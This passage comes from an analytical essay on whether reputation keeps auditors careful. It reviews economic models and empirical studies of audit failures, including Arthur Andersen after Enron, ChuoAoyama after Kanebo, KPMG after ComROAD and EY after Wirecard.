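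A lax auditor likewise saves a little on each case in return for a small chance of disaster. It has an easier time than the fund manager in one respect, because no market puts a price on its laxity. The fund manager must accept a higher chance of ruin to report higher returns, because the options market charges him for risk.

The argument against deposits is weaker for auditors than for fund managers. It relies on skilled fund managers being able to earn unusually high returns on their own money, whereas being careful at auditing doesn't make anyone a better investor. A large enough deposit could deter lax auditors without driving away careful ones, although in the rare-failure example it would have to be about $2.5 billion.

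### When the only news is bad news

A restaurant can build a reputation through enthusiastic reviews, but the public hears about a dam inspector mainly when a dam fails. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how a firm's reputation, defined as the market's belief about its quality, affects its incentive to invest in quality. Quality in the model depends on past investment and lasts for some time, much as an audit firm's trained staff and good habits do.

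When buyers learn from good news, firms with poor reputations have the strongest reason to invest in quality, because a success would raise their standing the most. Firms with excellent reputations have less reason to invest, so reputations tend to converge. When buyers learn only from bad news, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that reputations move further apart. A trusted firm invests because a failure would do it a lot of damage, while a distrusted firm lets its quality decline because it has little left to lose and no single event can show buyers that it has improved.

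The bad-news model also has many possible outcomes, because the market's beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If outsiders expect auditors of a certain standing to do careful work, each year without a disaster raises those auditors' reputations and gives them more to protect. If outsiders expect laxity, such a year earns an auditor little credit, so it has little reason to be careful. Two countries with equally capable auditors could therefore end up with very different standards.

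Auditors have the clearest incentive to protect their reputation when only bad work can lead to a failure, because one failure then destroys that reputation completely. If careful auditors sometimes fail too, outsiders may attribute a trusted auditor's failure to bad luck. Suppose lax auditors fail 1% of the time and careful ones 0.1%. An observer who was 50% confident that an auditor was careful would be only 9% confident after one failure, but an observer who was 99% confident would still be 91% confident. The most trusted auditors may therefore have little to fear from a single failure.

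*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies whether such reputations can last. Applied to auditing, the argument is that some auditors might be careful on principle and others only when it pays, and readers of their reports can't tell which is which. An auditor who is careful only when it pays can begin by imitating a principled one. Once readers are nearly certain that it is principled, a bad result hardly changes their minds, so it starts to cut corners. Over many cases its results get worse, and readers eventually realise that it isn't principled.

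Cripps and colleagues proved that when others see only noisy evidence of someone's behaviour, that person cannot permanently keep a reputation for acting in a way that would not serve their interests if everyone knew their motives. The theorem still allows an auditor known to care only about money to remain careful if careful work is profitable. Klein and Leffler's price premium was meant to make it profitable, but the premium needed becomes enormous when failures are rare.

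The theorem is also about the very long run. If cutting corners raises the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, an auditor with ten cases a year could cut corners for a century and still have about a 37% chance of a clean record. When failures are that rare, a careless auditor may keep a good reputation for far too long.

### Why lax auditors can drive out careful ones

As long as careful and lax auditors look alike, careful work costs an auditor more without bringing in more business. In the earlier example, it cost $40,000 more per audit than sloppy work, so a lax auditor can undercut a careful one by up to that much.

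In Shapiro's model, a new auditor gives up that $40,000 on each audit until clients learn to trust it. This costs $13 million before interest if clients need to see 325 clean cases, and about $131 million if they need to see 3,270. Few new firms could afford that, and those that could might do better by being lax.

A lax auditor can avoid the distrust that Klein and Leffler expected buyers to have of a low price. It can charge the full price and spend the $40,000 it saves on advertising or on pleasing the client's managers. The client also has reason to want the cheapest report that outsiders will accept, and outsiders can't treat a low fee as a warning unless they know what the client paid.

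Foster and Young fear that unskilled managers could flood the hedge fund industry until investors lose confidence and withdraw, which would put both good and bad managers out of business. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the market for used cars. Buyers who can't spot a bad car will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. An audit market is less likely to disappear, because the law requires companies to buy audits. Instead, it could settle at a low standard that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

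An auditor may lose business even when clients can see that it is careful. American law requires auditors of larger listed companies to report serious weaknesses in the controls meant to catch accounting errors, and reporting one is a sign of good work. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, found that each additional weakness an audit office reported went with 2.2% lower growth in its number of clients over the next year and 6.1% lower growth in its fees. To measure the effect on everyone else, they excluded clients that left the office after receiving such a report. The drop was larger when the report concerned a bigger company or a more severe weakness.

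Cowle and Rowe also found that clients leaving offices that reported many weaknesses tended to move to offices that reported few. They cite a lawsuit in which a former senior manager at PwC alleged that a partner had refused to report a weakness because doing so would make the firm uncompetitive. The lawsuit is only one man's allegation. Some clients may also have left because their auditors turned away risky business, since the offices that reported more weaknesses ended up with less risky clients. Still, the pattern fits Coffee's view that many managers want an undemanding audit.

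### What restatements reveal about auditors

In financial auditing, outsiders can learn something about how careful an auditor is before a company collapses. Companies that find errors in their published accounts issue corrections called restatements, and each one suggests that an auditor missed something.

Chi, Lisic and colleagues (2018), in *Information in Financial Statement Misstatements at the Engagement Partner Level*, tested whether these errors at some of an audit partner's clients predicted errors at the partner's other clients. They used data from Taiwan, where every audit report names the two partners responsible, and tracked the lead partner's clients from 1996 to 2010. To avoid just picking up careless companies, they excluded any company that had misstated its accounts in the previous three years. They also required each partner to have at least three clients. This left 13,505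 observations, each covering one company in one year, and about 1% of them contained a misstatement.

A company's odds of misstating its accounts were about 1.75 times as high if another of its audit partner's clients had done so the year before. This figure comes from the study's regression coefficient of 0.56. Chi and colleagues describe the increase in probability as 13.28%, which is hard to reconcile with that coefficient.

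Outsiders can't see a misstatement until the company corrects it, so restatements are a better test of what the market could know. If another client of the same audit partner had announced a restatement in the past two years, the odds of a new misstatement were about 2.3 times as high. Restatements in the past year alone did not predict one, so an observer had to look further back. By contrast, misstatements elsewhere in the same audit firm the year before did not significantly predict a new one.

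A partner's recent restatement is a useful but weak warning sign. If a company normally has a 1% chance of misstating its accounts, the chance is a little over 2% when its audit partner has a recent restatement, so most of that partner's clients still won't misstate their accounts. The study also counts only errors that somebody later found and corrected, so a partner whose clients never admit to mistakes will look better than one whose clients do.

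Partners also lose clients after restatements. In a related sample of 12,174 observations, Chi and colleagues studied partner changes at companies that kept the same audit firm, excluding compulsory rotations. A partner with a restatement at another client in the past two years had nearly three times the odds of being replaced, and incoming partners were much less likely to have a recent restatement. Each restatement in the previous three years was associated with about three fewer clients, and partners had not made up the loss five years later. Panfilo and Mio (2019), in *Discussion of The Consequences of Providing Lower-Quality Audits at the Engagement Partner*, report that the published version of the study, with 25,182 observations up to 2016, also found client losses over the following five years.

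However, the punishment may come from audit firms rather than clients. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners* studied American audits from a period when the public couldn't see which partner was in charge. Restatements still led to partners being replaced, even at other clients whose own accounts had needed no correction. Those clients may not have known about the restatements, which suggests that audit firms were moving partners themselves. The Taiwanese changes also took place within audit firms, so the firms may have initiated some of them. An audit firm sees far more of a partner's work than outsiders do, so it could act before a scandal if it wanted to.

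Punishment can also make an auditor's later work worse. Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Does visibility of an engagement partner's association with recent client restatements increase fee pressures*, found that a partner's other clients pushed for lower fees after a restatement. This pressure lowered the quality of those clients' audits in the United States when the restatement was prominent or severe, but there was very little sign of such harm in Taiwan. The American result resembles the trap in the bad-news model, in which an auditor that loses its reputation also loses much of its reason to work carefully.

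### When do small failures predict large ones?

Small failures can make up for the shortage of large ones because observers see more of them. Suppose small errors turn up in 20% of a lax certifier's cases and 5% of a careful one's. An observer who counts them would need about 31 cases on average to go from 50% to 95% confidence that a careful certifier is careful. At ten cases a year, this takes about three years instead of decades or centuries.

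But this shows only that the certifier is careful about small problems. If 60% of certifiers that are careful about small problems are also careful about large ones, then evidence from small problems alone can't make an observer more than 60% confident that a certifier is careful about large ones.

Small failures are most informative when they have the same causes as large ones. A firm that gives its staff too little time will probably miss both minor errors and major frauds. A partner's character may matter too. Pittman, Stein and Valentine (2023), in *The importance of audit partners' risk tolerance to audit quality*, found that American companies were more likely to have material misstatements if their audit partner had a history of legal infractions. They interpret the infractions as a sign that the partner tolerates risk. If so, the same trait affects behaviour in very different settings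 and could link small audit lapses to large ones.

Other causes of disaster don't produce small errors first. The KPMG partner who audited VBS Mutual Bank had borrowed heavily from it, but his work for other clients might have looked sound. An auditor can also do every routine check thoroughly and still use a method that cannot detect the problem that leads to disaster, in which case its record on small errors would make it look safer than it is.

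Chi and colleagues' evidence from Taiwan shows that misstatements predict other misstatements, but not that they predict the collapse of a company. One way to get closer to knowing which auditors would catch serious problems is to plant some and see who finds them. Counting only the small errors that surface naturally could backfire, because auditors who know about the count have a reason to concentrate on those errors and neglect the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

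## What does the collapse of Arthur Andersen show?

Outsiders had several warnings about Arthur Andersen before its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen was then one of the world's five largest audit firms, with about 28,000 partners and employees in the United States. Nine months later it had stopped auditing public companies.

Arthur Andersen's collapse is the standard example of a market destroying an auditor that had lost its reputation. People use it to support both the claim that the market punished Andersen after its failures came to light and the claim that fear of such punishment had kept Andersen careful until then. Evidence for the first claim isn't evidence for the second, because clients could leave an auditor after a scandal even if the risk of losing them had never changed how it worked.

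### The audits that failed before Enron

Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company and Andersen client, went bankrupt in the early 1990s because of fraud. When Colonial's troubles began to surface, Andersen started destroying documents about it. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) reports that Andersen paid $3.5 million to settle with the state in 1993, $10.3 million to settle federal fraud charges in 1996, and $90 million to settle the remaining lawsuits in 1999. The federal settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back criminal charges as long as the firm keeps certain promises.

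Andersen settled two more cases in the months before Enron's troubles became public. In May 2001 it agreed to pay $110 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its work for the appliance maker Sunbeam, and the SEC sued the partner who had led the audit. In June it settled with the SEC over Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had been a client since 1971. The SEC had found that Andersen knowingly or recklessly issued false audit reports on the company between 1992 and 1997. Waste Management had to correct its earnings by $1.43 billion, the largest correction in the SEC's history.

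Andersen paid a $7 million fine over Waste Management and accepted a court order not to break securities law again, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Three partners paid between $30,000 and $50,000 each and lost the right to practise before the SEC for several years. The SEC also suspended a fourth partner, but by then Andersen had promoted him to head of global risk management. He had devised the firm's policy on keeping and destroying client documents, which later became central to the criminal case over Enron.

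Andersen remained one of the largest firms despite these scandals. In March 2002 it still had 2,300 audit clients, or 17% of all public companies, according to a letter from its lawyers reproduced in *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002).

### From Enron's losses to the Supreme Court

Enron was an energy company in Houston that did business with partnerships run by its own finance chief. Baird and Picker also reproduce part of an inquiry by Enron's board, which found that Andersen had helped structure many of these deals and that the directors had relied on its review of them. When managers presented one such deal to the directors in 2000, they put "accounting scrutiny" first in their list of risks and gave Andersen's review as one reason not to worry about it.

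Andersen had a central group of experts meant to advise local audit teams on difficult accounting questions. Brickey writes that Andersen let Enron's managers overrule this group. It also stopped one member, Carl Bass, from advising on Enron after the managers complained about him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2001 | Enron announces a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity |
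| 17 October | The SEC tells Enron that it has opened an inquiry |
| 23 October | Andersen's Enron team in Houston begins destroying documents on a large scale |
| 8–9 November | Andersen receives an SEC subpoena and tells staff to stop shredding |
| 2 December | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| 10 January 2002 | Andersen publicly admits the shredding |
| 14 March | The Justice Department releases an indictment of Andersen for obstructing justice |
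| 9 April | David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, pleads guilty to the same offence |
| June | A jury convicts Andersen |
| End of August | Andersen closes its public audit practice |
| 31 May 2005 | The Supreme Court overturns the conviction |

The charge concerned the destruction of documents, so prosecutors never had to prove that the audit was bad. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, so its decision didn't depend on the quality of the audit either. By then Andersen no longer had an audit practice.

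### When did the clients leave?

Loss of reputation alone does not seem to have destroyed Andersen, because few clients left when they heard about the shredding. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that about 95% of the clients in his sample did not switch auditors until after the indictment. If his sample was typical of all 2,300 clients, about 115 had left before the indictment on 14 March.

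Those figures understate how many clients wanted to leave. Only nine weeks passed between the admission and the indictment, and during that time Andersen was auditing the accounts of clients whose financial year ended in December. Changing auditors halfway through would have been expensive and might have delayed the accounts, so some clients may have decided in January to leave in the spring. But the figures could overstate the effect of reputation. Prosecutors were already investigating Andersen, and some clients may have left early in case it was charged.

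Barton's evidence on which clients left Andersen first supports the reputation theory better than the timing does. The clients that left early were the ones most visible to investors. More analysts and journalists followed them, institutions owned more of their shares, and they had recently raised more money by issuing securities. Most of them moved to another of the five largest firms. Such companies gain the most from an auditor investors trust, so the theory predicts they would be the quickest to replace one that had lost that trust.

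The evidence for another of the theory's predictions was weaker. Outsiders have more reason to want a trusted auditor when managers own few of the company's shares or the company has borrowed heavily, because managers then have more opportunity or reason to act against the interests of shareholders or lenders. But Barton found no link between either measure and when clients left Andersen or which auditor they hired next.

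Clients also seem to have responded to each other's departures. The University of Michigan's *Client defections* describes a study of about 900 of Andersen's listed clients between October 2001 and August 2002. More of them left when large companies had already gone and when the press had covered earlier departures. A company that left because others were leaving may have doubted that Andersen would survive, without forming its own opinion of the firm's audits. *An Examination of Auditor Choice using Evidence from Andersen's Demise* notes that some clients dismissed Andersen before finding a replacement, while many others stayed until its audit practice shut.

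Some of Andersen's clients followed their audit team to its new firm, so little changed for them except the name on the audit report. Blouin, Grein and Rountree found that companies were more likely to do this if changing auditors would have cost them more. Companies with more reason to worry about conflicts between managers and shareholders were more likely to cut ties with the team. The companies that followed their team evidently still trusted, or at least still wanted, the people who had audited them at Andersen.

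### The dispute over share prices

Andersen was a partnership with no shares of its own, so researchers studied its clients' share prices instead. If investors stopped believing Andersen's reports, shares in the companies whose accounts it had approved should have fallen. An event study tests this by measuring how far share prices moved when the news came out, beyond what movements in the wider market would explain.

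In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) studied the 284 Andersen clients in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, over the three days after Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents. These clients lost about 2% of their market value, and clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of Andersen's audits, especially those from Houston.

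The average loss was $37.1 million per client, or about $10.5 billion across 284 clients. Vanderbilt University's press release, *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002), mistakenly gave the average as the total.

In *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued that reputation had little to do with these losses. Oil prices fell sharply during the same three days, and Andersen's mix of clients by industry differed from that of its large rivals. Together, these could have made Andersen's clients do worse than its rivals' clients even if investors didn't care who had audited them.

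Suppose energy shares fall by 5% and all other shares by 1%. If 40% of one auditor's clients are energy companies and only 10% of another's are, the first auditor's clients lose 2.6% on average and the second's lose 1.4%. A researcher who ignored the difference in industries would wrongly attribute the gap of 1.2 percentage points to investors' distrust of the first auditor. The same problem arises when comparing clients of Andersen's Houston office with those of its other offices, because Houston is the centre of the American oil industry.

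Nelson and colleagues found that oil prices and industry mix accounted for the gap between Andersen's clients and its rivals' clients, and for the gap between Andersen's Houston office and its other offices. They also examined two other events in the Enron affair and found little sign of a reputation effect. *International effects of the Andersen accounting and auditing scandals*, another event study, by Handley-Schachler and Li, found no significant effect in Britain or the United States and only a brief one in Australia.

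Nelson and colleagues have the stronger argument, because one ordinary cause explains both of Chaney and Philipich's main results. But the Nelson study doesn't prove that investors ignored the shredding. The January sample includes 284 companies, all of which went through the same three days and the same economic news. A single shock could move many of their stock prices together, so the sample contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. This makes it hard to detect a modest reputation effect or rule one out.

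*Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) reports that the share prices of Andersen's clients fell on news of the March indictment. They fell further where the fees clients paid gave investors reason to doubt Andersen's independence. Investors would react this way if they were worried about the audits themselves.

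This is the best share-price evidence that investors cared about the quality of Andersen's work. But Chaney and Philipich could not show a similar pattern in January, using the amount clients paid Andersen for services other than auditing. The two studies covered different events and samples, and either difference might explain the conflicting results. Clients who bought a lot from Andersen may also have had more to replace if the firm closed, which would make their shares fall further even if investors thought their accounts were sound.

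Krishnamurthy and colleagues also studied clients that dismissed Andersen quickly. When the dismissal was announced, clients' shares did better if they had hired one of the four remaining large firms than if they had chosen a smaller firm or named no replacement. Investors may have valued the new auditor's reputation, or its ability to pay damages if a later audit failed. The large firms could also choose among Andersen's clients, so investors may have taken acceptance by one as a sign that a company's accounts were in good order.

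### Were Andersen's audits worse than its rivals'?

A market that punishes careless auditors should do the most damage to the worst of them. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, tested whether Andersen was the worst of the large firms. They counted how often about 1,000 large public companies restated their accounts between 1997 and 2001, adjusting for client size, region, industry and year. Andersen's clients did not restate significantly more or less often than those of the other large firms. Restatements became much more common during those years, but Andersen's share of them did not rise significantly.

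The comparison is less informative about rare disasters because it gives a minor correction the same weight as Waste Management's $1.43 billion restatement. It could miss an auditor that made an ordinary number of mistakes, a few of them enormous. Restatements are also uncommon enough that a real difference between firms could go undetected. Still, anyone who claims that the market singled out an unusually bad auditor has to explain Andersen's ordinary restatement record.

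If all the large firms were about equally careful, sensible investors should have trusted all of them less after Enron. *The Impairment of Auditor Credibility* reviews several studies that found little evidence of such a loss of trust. Perhaps investors thought Andersen was worse in ways that restatements don't show, or that its rivals would not have shredded documents. Or perhaps researchers can learn very little from share prices about what investors think of auditors, as the dispute over oil prices suggests.

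### Had the threat of punishment kept Andersen careful?

DeAngelo's argument about large firms implied that Andersen would be strict with Enron, which accounted for about $100 million of Andersen's $9.34 billion in revenue in 2001, or a little over 1%, according to Eisenberg and Macey. Suppose that Enron would certainly have left a strict auditor, that all clients were equally profitable for their size, and that being exposed for going easy on Enron would certainly destroy the firm. Going easy would then save Andersen about 1% of its business, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of exposure by less than about one percentage point.

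Duncan had much more at stake in keeping Enron as a client than the firm did. He spent all his working time on the account, so losing it could have cost him his position. Brickey reports that more than 85 Andersen accountants left to work for Enron between 1989 and 2000, and many of them had worked on its audit. A member of the audit team could therefore have seen an Enron executive as a former colleague or a possible employer.

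Before Enron, Andersen's experience suggested that it could survive a scandal. The Waste Management fine came to less than 0.1% of a year's revenue and the Sunbeam settlement to a little over 1%. A partner judging from these cases would have expected the firm to lose some money and suffer embarrassment, but not to collapse. Andersen ended up losing all of V in the earlier formula, but deterrence depends on how much its partners expected to lose when they were deciding how to handle Enron.

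The 2001 settlements came before the shredding but too late to influence Enron's earlier audits, because the deals that caused the trouble dated from 1997 to 2000. Brickey says that, in the government's view, Andersen destroyed the documents partly to avoid a finding that it had broken the court order from the Waste Management case. If so, the threat of punishment made Andersen more secretive. An auditor can protect its reputation by doing careful work, which makes failures less likely, or by making failures harder to trace. Fear of losing V is an incentive to do either, but after an audit has gone wrong, the auditor can protect its reputation only by concealing the failure.

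Andersen's lawyers denied that it had acted criminally. They argued that staff were following the firm's ordinary policy, which required them to throw out drafts and notes once the official file was complete. The same policy required them to keep everything if they learned of a lawsuit or subpoena, and staff did most of the shredding before the subpoena arrived.

Even on the least favourable reading of the case, reputation may have had some effect on Andersen's auditors. When deterrence works, partners refuse to approve a fraud, and there is no scandal to study. Andersen had thousands of clients, and a few disastrous audits don't show how many more there would have been if the firm had had nothing to lose. The restatement figures can't settle this either. All the large firms had valuable names to protect, so the threat of losing them could have made every firm more careful by the same amount,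 which would not appear as a difference between firms.

Andersen's collapse may have made some auditors more careful. A team at Brigham Young University compared recent audits by 199 former Andersen employees who are now partners at Big Four firms with audits by 1,446 of their peers. Only 0.8% of the former Andersen employees' clients later had to correct their accounts, and the team found consistent signs that these partners did better audits than their peers.

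However, the former employees who became partners were an unusual group. Sellers and Fogarty (2018), in *Long-Run Career Consequences for Andersen's Putative Partners*, followed 267 people who were managers at Andersen when it collapsed. They were much less likely than similar managers at another large firm to stay in public accounting or become partners. Those who became partners anyway may have been better auditors to begin with. Even if the collapse changed them, reading about it in a textbook might not have the same effect as watching their own firm disappear.

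### What the prosecution changed

The day before the indictment became public, Andersen's lawyers warned the Justice Department that criminal charges could destroy the firm. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their reasoning was sound. Under SEC rules, a convicted firm could not audit public companies without a special exemption, which the SEC had not promised. Even a client that thought Andersen's work was excellent now had good reason to look for another auditor.

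The insurance explanation could also account for the fall in clients' shares, because the indictment threatened Andersen's ability to pay damages. Andersen's lawyers said that closing the firm would leave less money for thousands of claimants. Brickey also cites a newspaper report that Deloitte and Ernst & Young had ended merger talks with Andersen over its legal liabilities.

Clients could have left Andersen because they distrusted its audits, because they expected it to lose its right to practise, or because they saw others leaving and did not want to be last. 5% left before the indictment in March and 95% left afterward, so something changed that month. But because these reasons arose together, the comparison doesn't show how many clients left for each one.

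Andersen's reputation probably had some influence on its prosecution. Brickey argues that the firm's earlier scandals, and its failure to learn from them, strengthened the case for charging the whole firm. A firm with a better record might have obtained a deferred prosecution agreement, as Andersen had in 1996. In that sense Andersen's bad name helped destroy it, but by influencing prosecutors, whereas the reputation theory relies on clients to impose the penalty.

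Nobody can know whether Andersen would have survived without the 2002 indictment. Clients might have kept leaving until it failed, or it might have paid another large settlement and recovered, as it had after Colonial Realty. To measure how much damage departing clients do on their own, researchers need to study scandals that left the auditor free to work and its clients free to keep it.

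## Do clients leave an auditor after a scandal, and do its fees fall?

Several scandals outside the United States test the effect of reputation better than Andersen's collapse could. In Japan and China, investors hardly ever won damages from auditors in the years studied, and German law capped what they could claim. Clients there had little reason to value a large auditor for the money it could pay out, so those who left after a scandal were more likely to be reacting to its reputation. Most of these auditors also stayed in business for at least a year afterward, so researchers can see what clients did before they were forced to move.

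### ChuoAoyama and the Kanebo fraud

ChuoAoyama was one of Japan's four largest audit firms and belonged to PwC's global network. In April 2005 its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices that July and arrested four of its auditors in September. The auditors on trial pleaded guilty in March 2006. On 10 May Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend its audit work for two months from 1 July, the first time it had imposed such a penalty on a major audit firm.

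Hardly any clients had left before that order. Murase, Numata and Takeda (2013), in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, counted only 30 out of about 800 that changed auditor between spring 2004 and spring 2006. In that time Kanebo had confessed, the police had taken auditors into custody and ChuoAoyama's board had resigned. The firm had also been implicated in frauds at three earlier clients, including Yamaichi Securities and Ashikaga Bank.

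Clients left ChuoAoyama quickly after the suspension order. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) covers companies on the two main sections of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. ChuoAoyama audited 469 of them in the financial year before the suspension, and it and its successor firms audited 362 in the year after. Its client turnover rate reached 23.7%, compared with 1.2% at the other large firms.

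In May 2006 PwC announced a new, smaller firm called Aarata, which took about 50 of ChuoAoyama's listed clients, including Sony and Toyota. The rest of the firm reopened in September as Misuzu. Because Aarata kept some of the biggest clients, PwC's network lost less business than the number of departures suggests. Its share of the Japanese market, measured by the market value of the companies it audited, fell from about 24% to 21%.

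### Did the clients leave because of the suspension?

The suspension gave clients a practical reason to change auditors, because Japanese law requires a company to have one at all times. Of the 453 clients Skinner and Srinivasan traced, 99 went without an auditor for two months and then returned, which the regulator seems to have tolerated. Another 199 hired a temporary auditor and then returned. The remaining 155, including those that moved to Aarata, appointed a new auditor and kept it. About two-thirds of the clients went back to a firm whose auditors had just admitted helping a client commit fraud.

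Skinner and Srinivasan attribute the departures to reputation. They argue that nobody expected the suspension to put ChuoAoyama out of business, since the regulator had timed it to start after the annual reporting season and the firm's partners were not leaving. The need to find a temporary auditor did not by itself make companies leave for good, because 199 clients used one and then returned.

The clients' choice of new auditors supports this view. Partners sign Japanese audit reports in their own names, and none of the clients that left PwC's network in 2006 had the same partner sign its accounts before and after the move. Some of Andersen's clients had followed their old audit team to a new firm, but the Japanese clients wanted different people as well as a different firm.

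Larger companies were more likely to leave, and so were companies with a high market value relative to their assets, whose worth depends more on future growth that outsiders find hard to judge. Companies whose president or chairman was a major shareholder were less likely to leave. These patterns fit the theory. The theory also predicts that companies with more debt, more foreign shareholders or more complicated businesses would be more likely to leave, but Skinner and Srinivasan found no consistent evidence of that.

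The timing is harder to explain by reputation alone. Of the 155 clients that left for good, only ten did so before the suspension order, and more than half moved in July, when the suspension took effect. A company that had to find a temporary auditor anyway had already done part of the work of changing. Skinner and Srinivasan read the notices that 40 departing clients had filed and found that the companies either gave no reason or cited the suspension in standard wording. They accept that some clients may have switched for reasons unrelated to audit quality.

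Clients probably took the order as a sign that the problems affected the whole firm, and it probably also made leaving easier. Reputation seems to have influenced which clients left after the regulator acted, but very few had left during the previous two years of arrests and confessions. In the earlier example with frequent failures, careful work was profitable only if exposure would destroy at least a quarter of the auditor's reputational capital. ChuoAoyama lost about a quarter of its clients, but only after guilty pleas and an unprecedented penalty.

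No more clients left Misuzu between the end of the suspension and mid-December 2006, so the wave of departures lasted about three months. Then accounting irregularities came to light at another client, the brokerage group Nikko Cordial. In February 2007 PwC announced that Misuzu would close, and its remaining clients had to leave. The table shows where clients went each time, using Murase and colleagues' figures for all listed companies.

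| New auditor | ChuoAoyama's 815 clients, 2006–07 | Misuzu's 567 clients, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuzu | 541 (66%) | closed |
| Aarata | 71 (9%) | 9 (2%) |
| The other three large firms | 138 (17%) | 438 (77%) |
| Smaller firms | 65 (8%) | 120 (21%) |

In 2006, clients with more reason to worry about reputation tended to avoid Misuzu. After Misuzu closed, such concerns explained less about which auditor a company chose. Murase and colleagues suggest that the remaining large firms were short of capacity and that clients saw less difference than before between large and small auditors. The second column is therefore weak evidence of what clients thought of Misuzu's audits. Whole audit teams moved to the new firms, so in many cases the same partners signed a company's accounts before and after the closure.

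PwC sent senior auditors from Britain and the United States to reform ChuoAoyama three months before the suspension, and its chief executive later said that PwC had given up a large amount of business in Japan to protect its quality. This is some of the clearest evidence that a global audit network will give up revenue to protect its reputation. But PwC acted only after the Kanebo fraud had become public, so this doesn't show that concern for reputation had made ChuoAoyama careful beforehand.

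### What happened to the clients' share prices?

Investors' reaction to the Kanebo affair is about as unclear as their reaction to Andersen's shredding. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that news of ChuoAoyama's poor audits significantly lowered its clients' share prices. Skinner and Srinivasan studied 11 events between July 2004 and May 2006, treating the clients as a single portfolio because their shares tended to move together. On average, the portfolio's return was only about 0.15% a day lower than market movements would predict, and just one event had a clear effect by itself.

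The two studies may differ partly because the scandal hurt companies with other auditors too. Numata and Takeda found that clients of the other large firms also lost value, though less. In the three days around the suspension order, share prices fell by 3.1% for ChuoAoyama's clients on the main section of the exchange and by 2.6% for other companies there. If some of the 2.6% fall reflected lower trust in Japanese auditors generally, comparing ChuoAoyama's clients with the market would understate the scandal's effect. The news also came out over almost two years, so it is hard to tell when investors learned that the audits were bad.

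### KPMG and ComROAD

Germany had a similar scandal in 2002. KPMG had audited ComROAD, a company listed on the country's exchange for young growth companies, since ComROAD was founded in 1995. KPMG resigned in February, and a special audit found that a large part of ComROAD's revenue came from fictitious dealings with a sham company in Asia. KPMG then withdrew its approval of three years of accounts.

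*Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) studied how investors and KPMG's other clients reacted to the scandal. According to the summary in *Auswirkungen des Wirecard-Skandals auf die Reputation des Abschlussprüfers* (Koch and Großeastroth, 2022), shares in those clients fell by an average of 3% on news of the scandal, and KPMG lost twice as many clients in 2002 as in an average earlier year. No regulator had suspended KPMG, so these departures are clearer evidence of a reputation effect than those from ChuoAoyama.

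It isn't certain, however, that the clients chose to leave. Weber and colleagues report that those leaving were mostly small and recently listed, like ComROAD, and such companies might worry most about being compared with it. But Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG also had good reason to drop risky clients after the scandal, and that the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. KPMG announced that it would re-examine the accounts of all its clients on that exchange, which suggests it was worried about what it might find.

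### EY after Wirecard

The payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after EY refused to approve its 2019 accounts because it could find no evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts. EY had audited Wirecard since 2009 and kept approving its accounts after the *Financial Times* began reporting on irregularities in 2015. A report commissioned by the German parliament listed several signs that the audits had been poor.

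Koch and Großeastroth followed the 90 companies in Germany's two main share indices, the DAX and the MDAX. In 2021, the first year after the collapse, EY neither lost nor gained a client among them. In 2022 it lost eight of its 22 clients and again gained none. No other auditor in their data had as bad a year between 2016 and 2022.

They think companies may have waited to see how the affair developed, and note that choosing a new auditor under European rules can take close to a year. All eight companies that left belonged to the MDAX, the index of smaller companies. At Andersen, by contrast, the most visible clients left first. Large companies may find it harder to change auditors, especially if they use the other three big firms as consultants.

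Koch and Großeastroth describe all eight changes as voluntary because no law yet required these companies to change auditors. But European law forces listed companies to change auditors after a fixed period, and six of the eight would have had to do so by 2024. The scandal seems to have made EY lose those six clients two years earlier than it otherwise would have. Only Commerzbank and the software company TeamViewer, which could have kept EY until 2028 and 2029 respectively, left much more than two years early.

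This affects the size of the quality bond, because an auditor that loses a client loses only the profit that the client would otherwise have brought in. If all eight clients had brought in the same annual profit, the scandal would have cost EY two years of profit from each of six clients, six years from Commerzbank and seven from TeamViewer, or 25 client-years in total. If all eight had left with ten years still to run, it would have cost EY 80. Compulsory rotation, which regulators introduced to make auditors more independent, therefore also reduces how much an auditor stands to lose from a damaged reputation.

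EY also won no new clients in either year, a loss these figures leave out, after gaining three in the four years before 2020. With numbers this small, that could be chance, but 40% of executives in a German magazine survey said they would not hire EY for an audit in future.

Shareholders, for whom companies supposedly hire a trusted auditor, showed much less concern. In Germany they vote on the auditor every year. The average vote against EY was 3.2% before the scandal and 2.6% after it, and the two leading firms that advise big investors on how to vote kept recommending EY. Opposition was higher at the eight companies that left EY, at about 7% in 2021. But it had already averaged 5.4% there before Wirecard collapsed, compared with 1.2% at the companies that stayed. The scandal may therefore have been the last of several reasons those eight companies left.

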